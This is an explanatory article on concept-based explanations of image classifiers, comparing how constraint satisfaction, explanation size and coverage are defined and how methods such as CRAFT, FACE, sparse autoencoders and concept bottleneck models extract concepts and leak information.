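# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: constraint satisfaction, explanation size and coverage

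## What the explanations are and what the three scores measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list, such as ship, deer or truck. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and a person reading the numbers inside a trained network cannot tell what they mean. A concept-based explanation explains the network's answer in terms of properties that people recognise in pictures, such as "water", "striped fur" or "yellow beak". It may concern one picture or a whole collection. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2017 to mid-2023, sorts the methods for producing such explanations into nine categories.

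Constraint satisfaction measures whether an explanation meets the conditions set for it, explanation size is the number of concepts it needs, and coverage measures how many of the images it accounts for. Researchers compute each score in several ways, so two papers can report the same percentage for different things.

### Encoder, head and concept

Most methods start by cutting the network in two. The *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers, the *embedding*, and the *head* turns the embedding into a class. The cut can fall at any layer. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) makes it just before the last layer, because earlier layers respond mostly to textures and edges while later ones respond to recognisable parts of objects. With the cut there, the head usually just computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding for each class and picks the class with the largest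 sum.

A *concept* is a property that can be present in an image to some degree. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that gives every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The definition does not specify where concepts come from. Poeta and colleagues find four sources in the literature: attributes people define in advance, clusters the network learns on its own, prototypes (training images, or pieces of them, that serve as typical examples), and phrases from written descriptions of a class.

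Inside the classifier a concept needs some physical counterpart, which may be a direction in the space of embeddings, a single unit, or a prototype against which the network compares new images. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use directions. Each concept is a vector $c$ in the same space as the embedding $z$, and the concept's *strength* in an image is the cosine of the angle between the two:

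$$\text{strength} = \cos(z, c) = \frac{z \cdot c}{\|z\|\,\|c\|}$$

The cosine is positive when the embedding points in the concept's direction, negative when it points away, and zero when the two are perpendicular. Canizales and colleagues keep the sign in their explanations, so an explanation of a ship image can contain "bay" with a plus and "countryside" with a minus. The geometry doesn't determine how large the cosine must be for "water" to count as present, so someone has to choose a threshold. Any score based on counting the images that contain water depends on that threshold.

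Not every author requires a concept to be something a person could name. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) define a concept as whatever information activates one particular neuron, and they concede that neurons in the middle of a network rarely correspond to features like "pointy ears". They chose this definition to keep their method general, but an explanation with three such concepts may be much harder to read than one with three nameable ones.

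Researchers extract concepts either after a classifier has been trained or as part of its training. In *post-hoc extraction*, they look for concepts in the embeddings of a trained classifier without changing it. In *integrated extraction*, they train the classifier so that its predictions pass through concepts. In the best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, the head receives only the concept scores. According to Poeta and colleagues, post-hoc extraction is the only option when the model already exists, and it does not reduce accuracy, but it cannot guarantee that the network uses the concepts found. Integrated extraction makes the concepts part of the computation, but it often lowers accuracy, particularly when the list of concepts is too short to tell the classes apart. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a further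 problem called leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, a score labelled "red wing" may carry information about more than the redness of the wing.

### Where the network looks and what it sees

A heatmap, the more familiar way to explain an image classifier, colours each part of the picture according to its influence on the output. A concept explanation instead describes what the network detects in the influential parts.

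A person looking at a heatmap assumes, without noticing, which feature the network responded to. If the hot region lies on a bird's head, the viewer assumes the feature was the beak, though the network may have responded to the colour of the feathers around it. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) treats this possible mismatch as a more basic fault of heatmaps than their technical faults.

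*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) adds an example that a heatmap handles especially badly. An entomologist identifies a green metallic sweat bee by its green head and thorax, the pollen on its hind legs, and the absence of both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. A heatmap can highlight the green thorax in a photograph, but it cannot mark missing hair or show that all four conditions must hold together. The paper's system, FLUENT, illustrates the absent properties with photographs of other bees that have them.

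Concept methods have the opposite weakness, since a list of concepts does not show where each one appears in the image. Some recent systems provide both the concepts and their locations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces a separate map for each concept and combines the maps, weighting each one by how much the class probability drops when that concept's region is blanked out.

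However, the name given to what a network detects may be wrong. Bhusal and colleagues ran two extraction methods on one classifier's rabbit images. An older method, CRAFT, ranked "head" as the most important concept, while their own ranked "fur" on the body first. Both answers are readable, and a person would probably have guessed "head", but readability is not evidence of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects the classifier's actual computation.

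Users also do not always find concepts easier. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. The static concept version, a bar chart with the missing concepts crossed out, confused 16 of them. Participants rated it significantly easier to connect picture and meaning when they could hover over an explanation to see which body part belonged to which pixels.

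### Three meanings of constraint satisfaction

*Constraint satisfaction* is the share of cases in which an explanation meets the conditions set for it. There is no standard list of conditions, and the phrase has at least three uses in this literature.

Some conditions apply to the explanation itself. A *sufficient set* of concepts keeps the prediction unchanged when only those concepts are held in place. A *contrastive set* changes the prediction when its concepts are removed and all the others are kept. Either kind is *subset-minimal* if no concept can be dropped without breaking its condition, although a smaller set of other concepts may exist. Authors disagree about how to treat the concepts outside a sufficient set. Canizales and colleagues erase them by editing the embedding so that their strength falls to zero. Hoarau and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the prediction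 to stay the same whatever values those concepts take. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies similar requirements to integrated models, with prototypes as the concepts. An algorithm that searches until it finds a sufficient set will score 100% on the image it searched. The percentage is informative when it measures how often the same set works on other images.

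Other conditions are rules about the world. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) study classifiers in general, not just image classifiers. They distinguish impossible combinations ("men cannot be pregnant") from dependencies ("if it rains, then the road is certainly wet"). Ignoring such rules produces superfluous explanations. Suppose a classifier answers yes for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are each sufficient and subset-minimal. But every pregnant person in this example is a woman, so "pregnant" is superfluous because "woman" covers all the same cases. Cooper and Amgoud construct cases in which the number of superfluous explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

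For images, the rules usually come from people who know the subject. Mirhaji and colleagues take theirs from experts. Kalampalikis and colleagues build relations between concepts into the network, so that "clothes" and "goods" exclude each other and "tops" falls under "clothes". An explanation can obey every such rule and still misdescribe the classifier. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT selects a rule that interprets the predicted evidence by the domain's standards and does not reconstruct the network's internal decision process.

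Researchers also use the word "constraint" when they describe how they fit the extractor, the procedure that finds the concepts. Bhusal and colleagues approximate each embedding as a sum of concept vectors and allow no negative numbers, so that concepts cannot cancel one another. They also add a penalty when the head's predictions on the approximated embeddings drift from its predictions on the originals. They call this a constraint too, but only the ban on negative numbers holds exactly. The penalty is one term in a sum, and the user sets its weight, which determines how much drift is possible.

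The fitting procedure enforces restrictions of this sort, so meeting one doesn't show that it improves anything. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes an extractor in which every concept direction must be a weighted average of real data points, a restriction meant to make the extracted concepts more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that when the restriction was switched off and the starting point kept, the instability score in the vision experiment fell from 0.243 to 0.068, and the concepts reconstructed the embeddings better. At least in those experiments, the restriction made both stability and reconstruction worse.

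### Counting concepts and counting images

*Explanation size* for a single image is the number of concepts in its explanation. For a dataset, it is the number of distinct concepts used across all the explanations, or the number that an integrated model keeps. The dataset count can be far larger than the count for any one image. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the dataset count, measuring compactness as the number of concepts that remain after selection for the whole model.

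An explanation can also apply to a class, which is a level between one image and the whole dataset. *ReCBM* (2026) gives compact sets of concepts for an entire task and for each class separately. A set is sufficient if it preserves predictive performance to a required level. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the search found sufficient sets for 166 species. An average size over those 166 would leave out the other 34, which may well be the species that need the most concepts.

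In some methods, the user sets the size of the explanation. Extractors like the one in *FACE* need the number of concepts before fitting begins. Bhusal and colleagues therefore measure simplicity by the Gini index, which is high when a few concepts account for most of the importance, however many concepts there are in total.

Explanation size matters because readers have limited patience. Panigrahi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users felt overwhelmed by lists that can include every annotated object in a dataset. One common dataset has 1,197. In their own study, half of the 24 participants said a slider for hiding less important items made the explanations less overwhelming.

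*Coverage* is the share of a stated group of images to which an explanation, or a small collection of explanations, applies. The idea is older than most concept methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, explained predictions with if-then rules, for example that a model will almost always predict a low salary for a person with no education beyond high school. They wanted explanations with high coverage, high precision and low effort, which correspond closely to the scores in use now. Coverage was how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, precision was how accurate those predictions are, and effort was the work of understanding and applying the explanation, approximated by the length of the rule. They searched for the shortest rule that reached a set precision, and observed that longer rules cover less. In the version of the method that *MAnchors*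 (2025) sets out, the goal is instead to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough. Under either goal, a coverage figure is informative only if the precision is also known.

For a collection of explanations, Canizales and colleagues count the images to which at least one of the best $K$ explanations applies. They divide this count by the number of images in the group, leaving out any image on which the test fails even with every concept kept. The images in a group share a true class and a predicted class, such as all the ships that the network correctly classes as ships. When they merged several groups into one, the coverage of individual explanations dropped sharply, as expected, since an explanation that fits ships won't necessarily fit cats.

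Several papers use "coverage" in other senses. In FLUENT, it is the assumption that every image satisfies one of the experts' rules. In *ConEx*, "spatial coverage" is the overlap between the concepts' regions and the outline of the object. Elisha and colleagues' "occurrence rate", the fraction of a class's images that contain a concept, is much closer to coverage in the ordinary sense. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), "concept coverage" is the share of the network filters relevant to a concept that belong to one group. *AnyBottle* tracks the share of variation in a reference model's outputs that the chosen concepts explain. This is also a reasonable measure of how much the concepts account for, but it cannot be compared with a share of images.

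### Ten ships

To see how the three scores interact, suppose a classifier correctly labels ten images "ship". The concept "water" is present in eight of them, and in six of those eight it is sufficient on its own to keep the prediction. "Water" and "hull" are both present in five images, and together they are sufficient in all five. A third concept, "crane", is sufficient wherever it is present, and it covers two images that the pair does not.

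| Explanation | Satisfaction | Size | Coverage, if the concepts need only be present | Coverage, if they must also keep the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Water and hull | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Water and hull, or else crane | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 | 70% | 70% |

Adding "hull" to "water" makes the explanation reliable, but it then covers three fewer images. Allowing "crane" as an alternative recovers two of those images without making the explanation less reliable, but it adds a third concept. That concept counts only towards the explanation's size for the whole dataset, because explaining a single ship image takes at most two concepts.

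The explanation with the highest coverage differs between the last two columns. If coverage counts every image where the concepts are present, "water" scores highest, at 80%. If it counts only the images where the explanation is valid, "water" drops to 60%, which is its satisfaction multiplied by its presence (0.75 × 0.80), and the three-concept collection scores higher. The two definitions agree whenever satisfaction is 100%. Cooper and Amgoud can define coverage as the set of cases in which an explanation's conditions hold because their explanations guarantee the prediction in every such case. For less reliable explanations, an author has to state which definition is in use before coverage scores can be meaningfully compared.

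Requiring subset-minimality changes the figures again. "Water" alone is insufficient in only two of the eight images that contain it, so in at least three of the five images with both concepts, "hull" could have been dropped. The pair is therefore a minimal explanation for at most two images, which lowers its satisfaction from 100% to 40% or less and its coverage from 50% to 20% or less. Canizales and colleagues measure coverage this way, counting only the images for which a set is a minimal explanation.

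## How concepts are extracted after training or built in during it

Concepts like "water", "hull" and "crane" in the ship example must either be found inside a trained network or built into a network during training. The method determines how many concepts are available and how much of the embedding they can account for, so it limits every score computed afterwards.

### Splitting embeddings into non-negative parts

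Two older post-hoc methods, ICE and CRAFT, rely on non-negative matrix factorisation. Zhang and colleagues published ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) in 2021, and Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, changed what goes into the factorisation. Both methods stack embeddings into a table $A$, with one row per image or piece of an image, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables:

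$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad \min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| A - U W^\top \|_F^2$$

The objective is half the sum of the squared differences between the table and its approximation. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one piece contains. Because no entry may be negative, the embeddings must be non-negative too. This holds for layers that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

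A user of ICE supplies images of one class and picks the number of concepts. ICE works on the feature map just before the network averages over positions, when each cell of a grid laid over the image still has its own list of numbers. For each concept, ICE outputs a map of where in the image the concept is strong and a contribution to the class score. The contribution is the concept's average strength multiplied by a weight computed from the head. Kůr and colleagues show that these contributions and the head's constant term add up exactly to the head's score for the reconstructed embedding. The score for the original embedding may differ.

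Fel and colleagues objected that ICE finds concepts tied to a position, so that grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top become two concepts. This is hard to see from the description by Kůr and colleagues, in which all positions share one list of concept vectors. CRAFT therefore takes random crops of each image, resizes them and factorises their embeddings. It uses all images that the classifier assigns to the class, even wrongly, because the aim is to explain the classifier rather than the labels. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the embedding.

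Late layers can blend several concepts into one that people can't interpret. When that happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their embeddings at an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts by their total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that involves a given concept when the strengths of all the concepts vary. For a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a classifier labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

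In both ICE and CRAFT, the user fixes the number of concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues report in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that ICE used 10 and CRAFT 25, and they call such counts arbitrary. Their method uses the average number of segments that an image-segmentation model finds per image. It also gives each concept several directions instead of one, and adds a leftover component for whatever no concept covers. The contributions sum exactly to the class score only because the leftover is counted among them. In the paper's illustrative example, the completeness score is 0.66.

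### FACE: a penalty on changed predictions

ICE and CRAFT do not use the head when they fit the concepts. To test how this affects accuracy, Bhusal and colleagues took images that the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, replaced each embedding with its reconstruction and ran the head again. Accuracy on the class "train" fell to 40% with CRAFT's reconstructions. With reconstructions from their own method, FACE, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class they tried.

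FACE keeps the factorisation and adds the penalty on drifting predictions:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| A - U W^\top \|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UW^\top)\big)$$

Here $p$ stands for the class probabilities that the head produces, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Like CRAFT, FACE takes the embeddings of one class and returns a list of concept vectors ranked by Sobol index. The user sets the number of concepts and the weight $\lambda$.

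By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities sum to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a small divergence guarantees that the two sets are close. This guarantee is weak at the divergence FACE reaches on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ResNet-34, the divergence was 0.220, so the differences could sum to as much as 0.66 and the probability of a single class could differ by up to 0.33. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces sorted into four classes for the experiment, the divergence was 0.021, so the probability of a single class could differ by at most about 0.10.

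Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with two tests. Concept deletion removes concepts from the embedding, most important first, and scores how steeply accuracy falls. Concept insertion starts from an empty embedding and scores how quickly accuracy recovers as the concepts return. They measured sparsity by the Gini index of the importance values. All methods had 25 concepts, and the images came from ten ImageNet classes, five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and the four CelebA classes. Higher is better throughout, and these are the results for ResNet-34:

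| Dataset | Score | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | Sparsity | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| COCO | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO | Deletion | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO | Sparsity | 0.623 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
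| CelebA | Sparsity | 0.662 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

FACE also came first on all nine scores with a second classifier, MobileNetV2. Its deletion score on COCO was 0.905, compared with 0.571 for CRAFT. FACE's lead on ImageNet and COCO is mostly much larger than the spread over five runs, but on CelebA with ResNet-34, its lead over CRAFT in both faithfulness tests is within that spread. The design of the insertion test also somewhat favours FACE, because the test runs the head on embeddings rebuilt from concepts, and only FACE uses the head's output during fitting.

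Bhusal and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO but $10^{5}$ for CelebA. On ImageNet and COCO, faithfulness dropped sharply once $\lambda$ passed about 1,000. The Gini index also rose with the number of concepts, so by this measure a longer list counts as a sparser explanation. The researchers ran no study with people, so it is unknown whether the penalty makes the concepts easier or harder to recognise.

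### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation methods usually start afresh for every class and describe it with a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder learns one large stock of concepts for all images, usually many more than there are numbers in the embedding, and only a few of them are active in any one image. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use the common form. From an embedding $z$, the autoencoder computes concept scores $u$ and then rebuilds the embedding from the scores:

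$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top z), \qquad \hat z = W_D^\top u, \qquad \min\; \|\hat z - z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|u\|_1$$

The last term is the sum of the concept scores times a weight. It penalizes every active concept, so most scores end up at zero. The method takes a large set of unlabeled images and returns a concept vector for each entry of $u$, along with a way to score new images.

The user fixes the total number of concepts by choosing the length of $u$. The number active in one image depends on $\lambda$ and the image. A variant called TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which lets the user cap the number per image too. Rao and colleagues point out that having few active concepts does not guarantee that each one corresponds to something a person would recognise.

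### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Factorisations and sparse autoencoders both use one map to turn the embedding into concept scores and a second map to turn the scores back into an embedding. Kůr and colleagues call this pair of maps a *concept autoencoder* and derive limits on how much of the classifier's output it can lose.

Write the classifier as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, with encoder $h$ and head $g$. Let $E$ be the map from embedding to concept scores and $D$ the decoder that maps them back. Three errors matter, each a root-mean-square difference over the images:

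- The *reconstruction error* RE compares the embedding $h(x)$ with the rebuilt embedding $D(E(h(x)))$.
- The *fidelity error* FE compares the classifier's output $f(x)$ with $g(D(E(h(x))))$, the output when the head receives the rebuilt embedding.
- The *model completeness error* MCE is the smallest error with which any function of the concept scores $E(h(x))$ can reproduce $f(x)$. (Strictly it is an infimum, a value that the functions may only approach.)

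The result is a chain:

$$\mathrm{MCE} \;\le\; \mathrm{FE} \;\le\; L \cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

The right-hand inequality needs an assumption about the head. There must be a constant $L$, the Lipschitz constant, such that moving the embedding by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. For a linear head, $L$ is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. For every image it then holds that

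$$\| f(x) - g(D(E(h(x)))) \| = \| g(h(x)) - g(D(E(h(x)))) \| \le L\, \| h(x) - D(E(h(x))) \|.$$

Squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root gives FE ≤ $L$ · RE. The left-hand inequality holds because the completeness error is defined as the smallest error over all functions of the concept scores. Decoding the scores and then applying the head is one such function, with error FE, so the completeness error is at most FE.

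For any one trained classifier, $L$ is a fixed number, so by the chain a small reconstruction error gives some control over predictions, though the bound may be too loose to be useful. Bhusal and colleagues write that it gives no control, but in their example the head can magnify the error without limit, which amounts to letting $L$ grow. Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound is for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, using five kinds of autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last block of convolutional layers, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head barely responds. Heads fitted directly to the concept scores lowered the fidelity error by at most about 9%.

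A method with a smaller error bound can still have a larger error. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had a smaller squared reconstruction error than FACE (0.296 against 0.497), but its predictions diverged more from the original ones (0.359 against 0.220).

The chain treats the concepts as a group and gives very little information about any single one. A small error does not show that the concepts are few or understandable. If every number in a ResNet-50 embedding counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and all three errors are zero, but there are 2,048 concepts. Mixing the scores of a readable set of concepts with an invertible matrix, and letting the decoder undo the mixing, leaves the errors unchanged but makes each score a blend that nobody could name. A low error also does not establish that the classifier uses each concept. A concept may improve the reconstruction only along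 a direction that the head ignores, which lowers the reconstruction error without changing any prediction.

Kůr and colleagues also study the contribution of each concept, which one can compute by adding the concept to an empty set, by removing it from the full set, or by multiplying its score by the output's sensitivity to it. If the decoder and head are both linear (up to constant terms), all three rules agree and the contributions add up to the score of the rebuilt embedding. With a non-linear decoder the rules can disagree, and the bound on the resulting error was roughly 250 to 700 times the error they measured. Even in the linear case, the contributions depend on which concepts are chosen, and those of a mixed, unreadable set add up just as exactly.

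### Concept vectors from captions

Concept vectors can also come from text, in which case there is no decoder and the chain does not apply. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To get a vector for "striped", a user writes several captions that mention stripes, runs them through the text encoder and averages the results. This requires no example images.

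This vector belongs to CLIP's space, while the classifier under study has its own. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map with a constant offset often connects the two well. They ran ImageNet's training images through both networks and solved

$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \| M h(x) + b - h_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x) \|_2^2,$$

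where $h$ is the classifier's encoder and $h_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's image encoder. The strength of a concept is then the cosine between the mapped embedding and the text vector. The objective concerns only the map, and no part of it selects concepts. The user does that by writing the vocabulary, and the length of the vocabulary is the number of concepts. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses the same kind of map, a language model and a vision-language model propose the candidate descriptions for each image instead.

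Moayeri and colleagues tested the concept strengths on RIVAL10, a set of images with labelled attributes. The strengths scored 0.8 at distinguishing images with an attribute from images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a linear head trained on the same strengths classified 93.8% of the images correctly. Either many mediocre concept strengths are enough for accurate classification when combined, or the strengths contain information beyond the attributes they are named after.

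CLIP's image and text embeddings are known to lie in separate regions of the shared space, so Canizales and colleagues subtract an average from each kind before comparing them. They also fit a map in the other direction, from CLIP to the classifier. Moayeri and colleagues had found that direction less accurate, which they attribute to CLIP's embeddings being shorter than those of most classifiers they studied. A good fit in either direction shows that one network's embedding predicts the other's, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's head uses "striped" at all. Canizales and colleagues address that question by erasing concepts.

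### Building the concepts in

In the concept bottleneck model, the integrated design that Koh and colleagues developed in 2020, the training images carry labels for concepts such as "black wings", and the encoder outputs one score per concept. Whoever draws up the list of labels therefore fixes the number of concepts. Training has two aims: a concept loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the scores are from the concept labels $c$, and a task loss $\mathcal{L}_y$ measures how far the prediction is from the class $y$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the ways to combine them:

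- *Independent* training fits the encoder by minimising $\mathcal{L}_c(h(x), c)$ and the head by minimising $\mathcal{L}_y(g(c), y)$, so the head learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way, then fits the head to the encoder's own scores by minimising $\mathcal{L}_y(g(h(x)), y)$.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(h(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(g(h(x)), y)$.

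A *hard* model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, while a *soft* model passes on the probability. Both allow interventions. If a user notices that the model has missed the black wings, they can correct that score, and the head recomputes the class.

Prototype networks need only class labels for training. ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares patches of the image with stored prototypes, and its head computes a weighted sum of the similarities. The designer sets the number of prototypes. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of its class, so every prototype in the finished network corresponds to a patch that a person can look at. Additional loss terms pull images toward prototypes of their own class and away from the others. It is harder to show a user which part of a new image matched a prototype.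 *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that such networks rely on image crops or enlarged heatmaps, which are only approximate.

Rao and colleagues build a bottleneck model, DN-CBM, on discovered concepts. They first train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of a large set of web images. Next they name each concept with the word whose text embedding is closest to the concept's vector, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. They then train a linear head on the concept scores, penalizing its weights so that each class tends to depend on few concepts. DN-CBM uses the same concepts for several datasets, including ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. Its predictions do not use the decoder, so reconstruction errors do not affect them directly. The concept names vary in quality. In a user study, participants found the images that most activated a concept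 less consistent when the concept's vector matched its name less closely.

FaCT places the autoencoder inside the network, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt embedding. Those layers are B-cos transforms, which have no constant terms and scale each output by how well the input lines up with the layer's weights. For any given input, such a layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and so does a stack of them. Every class score is therefore an exact sum of concept contributions:

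$$\text{score of class } y = \sum_k \text{contribution}_k$$

In one of the paper's examples, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The part of the autoencoder that computes concept activations has no constant terms either, so each activation is also an exact sum of contributions from pixels.

Removing a concept such as "yellow" may not lower the score by that concept's contribution to these sums, because the matrix depends on the input and so changes too. The sums also apply to FaCT, which runs on rebuilt embeddings, and not to a network without the autoencoder.

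The methods differ in which of their restrictions hold by design and which they only encourage through a term in the training objective:

| Method | Enforced by design | Only encouraged in training |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, CRAFT | No negative numbers | Close reconstruction |
| FACE | No negative numbers | Close reconstruction, unchanged predictions |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | No negative scores | Close reconstruction, few active concepts |
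| Concept bottleneck model | The head receives only the scores | Scores that match the concept labels |
| ProtoPNet | Each prototype is a real training patch | Images close to prototypes of their own class |
| DN-CBM | The head is linear and receives only the scores | Few active concepts, few concepts per class |
| FaCT | A cap on active concepts (TopK), contributions that sum to the class score | Close reconstruction |

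A designer can sometimes enforce a constraint during training instead of only encouraging it. In *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025) adjust CLIP-based concept vectors during training to make predictions more accurate. After each step, they pull back any vector that has moved further than a set radius from its starting point. Their method was more accurate than two comparable ones on four of five image collections, the exception being the CUB bird photographs. The method keeps every vector within the radius, but someone has to choose that radius, and staying within it does not prove that a vector still represents the concept its phrase describes, which no method in the table enforces.

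### Leakage

A concept bottleneck controls which scores reach the head but not what information those scores contain. The concept loss trains the "black wings" score to track black wings but does not penalise it for carrying other information, and the task loss rewards any extra information that helps predict the class. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. During training, the model may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes this hidden information, with unpredictable effects on the recommendation.

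They also ran a toy experiment with two concepts and a class that applies whenever at least one is present. With a low weight on the concept loss ($\lambda = 0.01$), the first concept's scores were distributed more like the class than like the concept.

A concept score can be perfectly accurate and still leak information about the class. Suppose the class applies when at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the other. Let the score for the first concept be 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is, and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the score identifies the first concept without error. It also reveals the class in every image, because the class applies unless the score is 0.1.

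One way to measure this is the concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted score and $c$ the true concept. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and the entropy $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to determine the class. In the example, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. The true concept provides 0.31 bits about the class and the score provides all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares pairs of concepts. In the example, the first score gives half a bit about the second concept, although the true concepts are independent.

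Under two other definitions, the example has no leakage, because the two true concepts already determine the class. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, the information about the class that the scores add once all the true concepts are known. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. Both measures detect leakage that makes up for missing concepts, but they can miss information that has moved from one score to another. This matters for interventions, because correcting the second score has no effect if the head has learned to predict the class from the first alone. The completeness chain does not help detect this, since a bottleneck model's scores reproduce its output exactly, whatever information they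 contain.

Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures predict how models behave under intervention better than earlier measures do. But a low leakage score does not show that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concepts-task leakage for four designs, with a single training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and so has more room for extra information, scored 0.098. ECBM, a design that predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, scored lowest, at 0.002.

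The simplest way to stop leakage is to train the encoder and head independently and round the scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad-hoc limit on information. Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete. For instance, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. In an experiment on CUB with varying numbers of concepts, the models that limit leakage lost more accuracy when the list was short. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign if training also minimises the task loss with every concept score set to its true value. Interventions then still work as a user expects, and accuracy should rise as the user corrects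 more concepts.

This is a good argument for leakage as a way to build useful classifiers, but a weaker one where explanation is the goal. Critics say that leakage prevents users from reconstructing the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for hard models. Their head receives only the rounded concepts, so those concepts account for every prediction, including the mistakes. An incomplete list makes such a model less accurate without making its explanations less complete. Leakage recovers the accuracy by letting predictions depend on information that the explanation does not name. This can happen even in a model that responds well to interventions.

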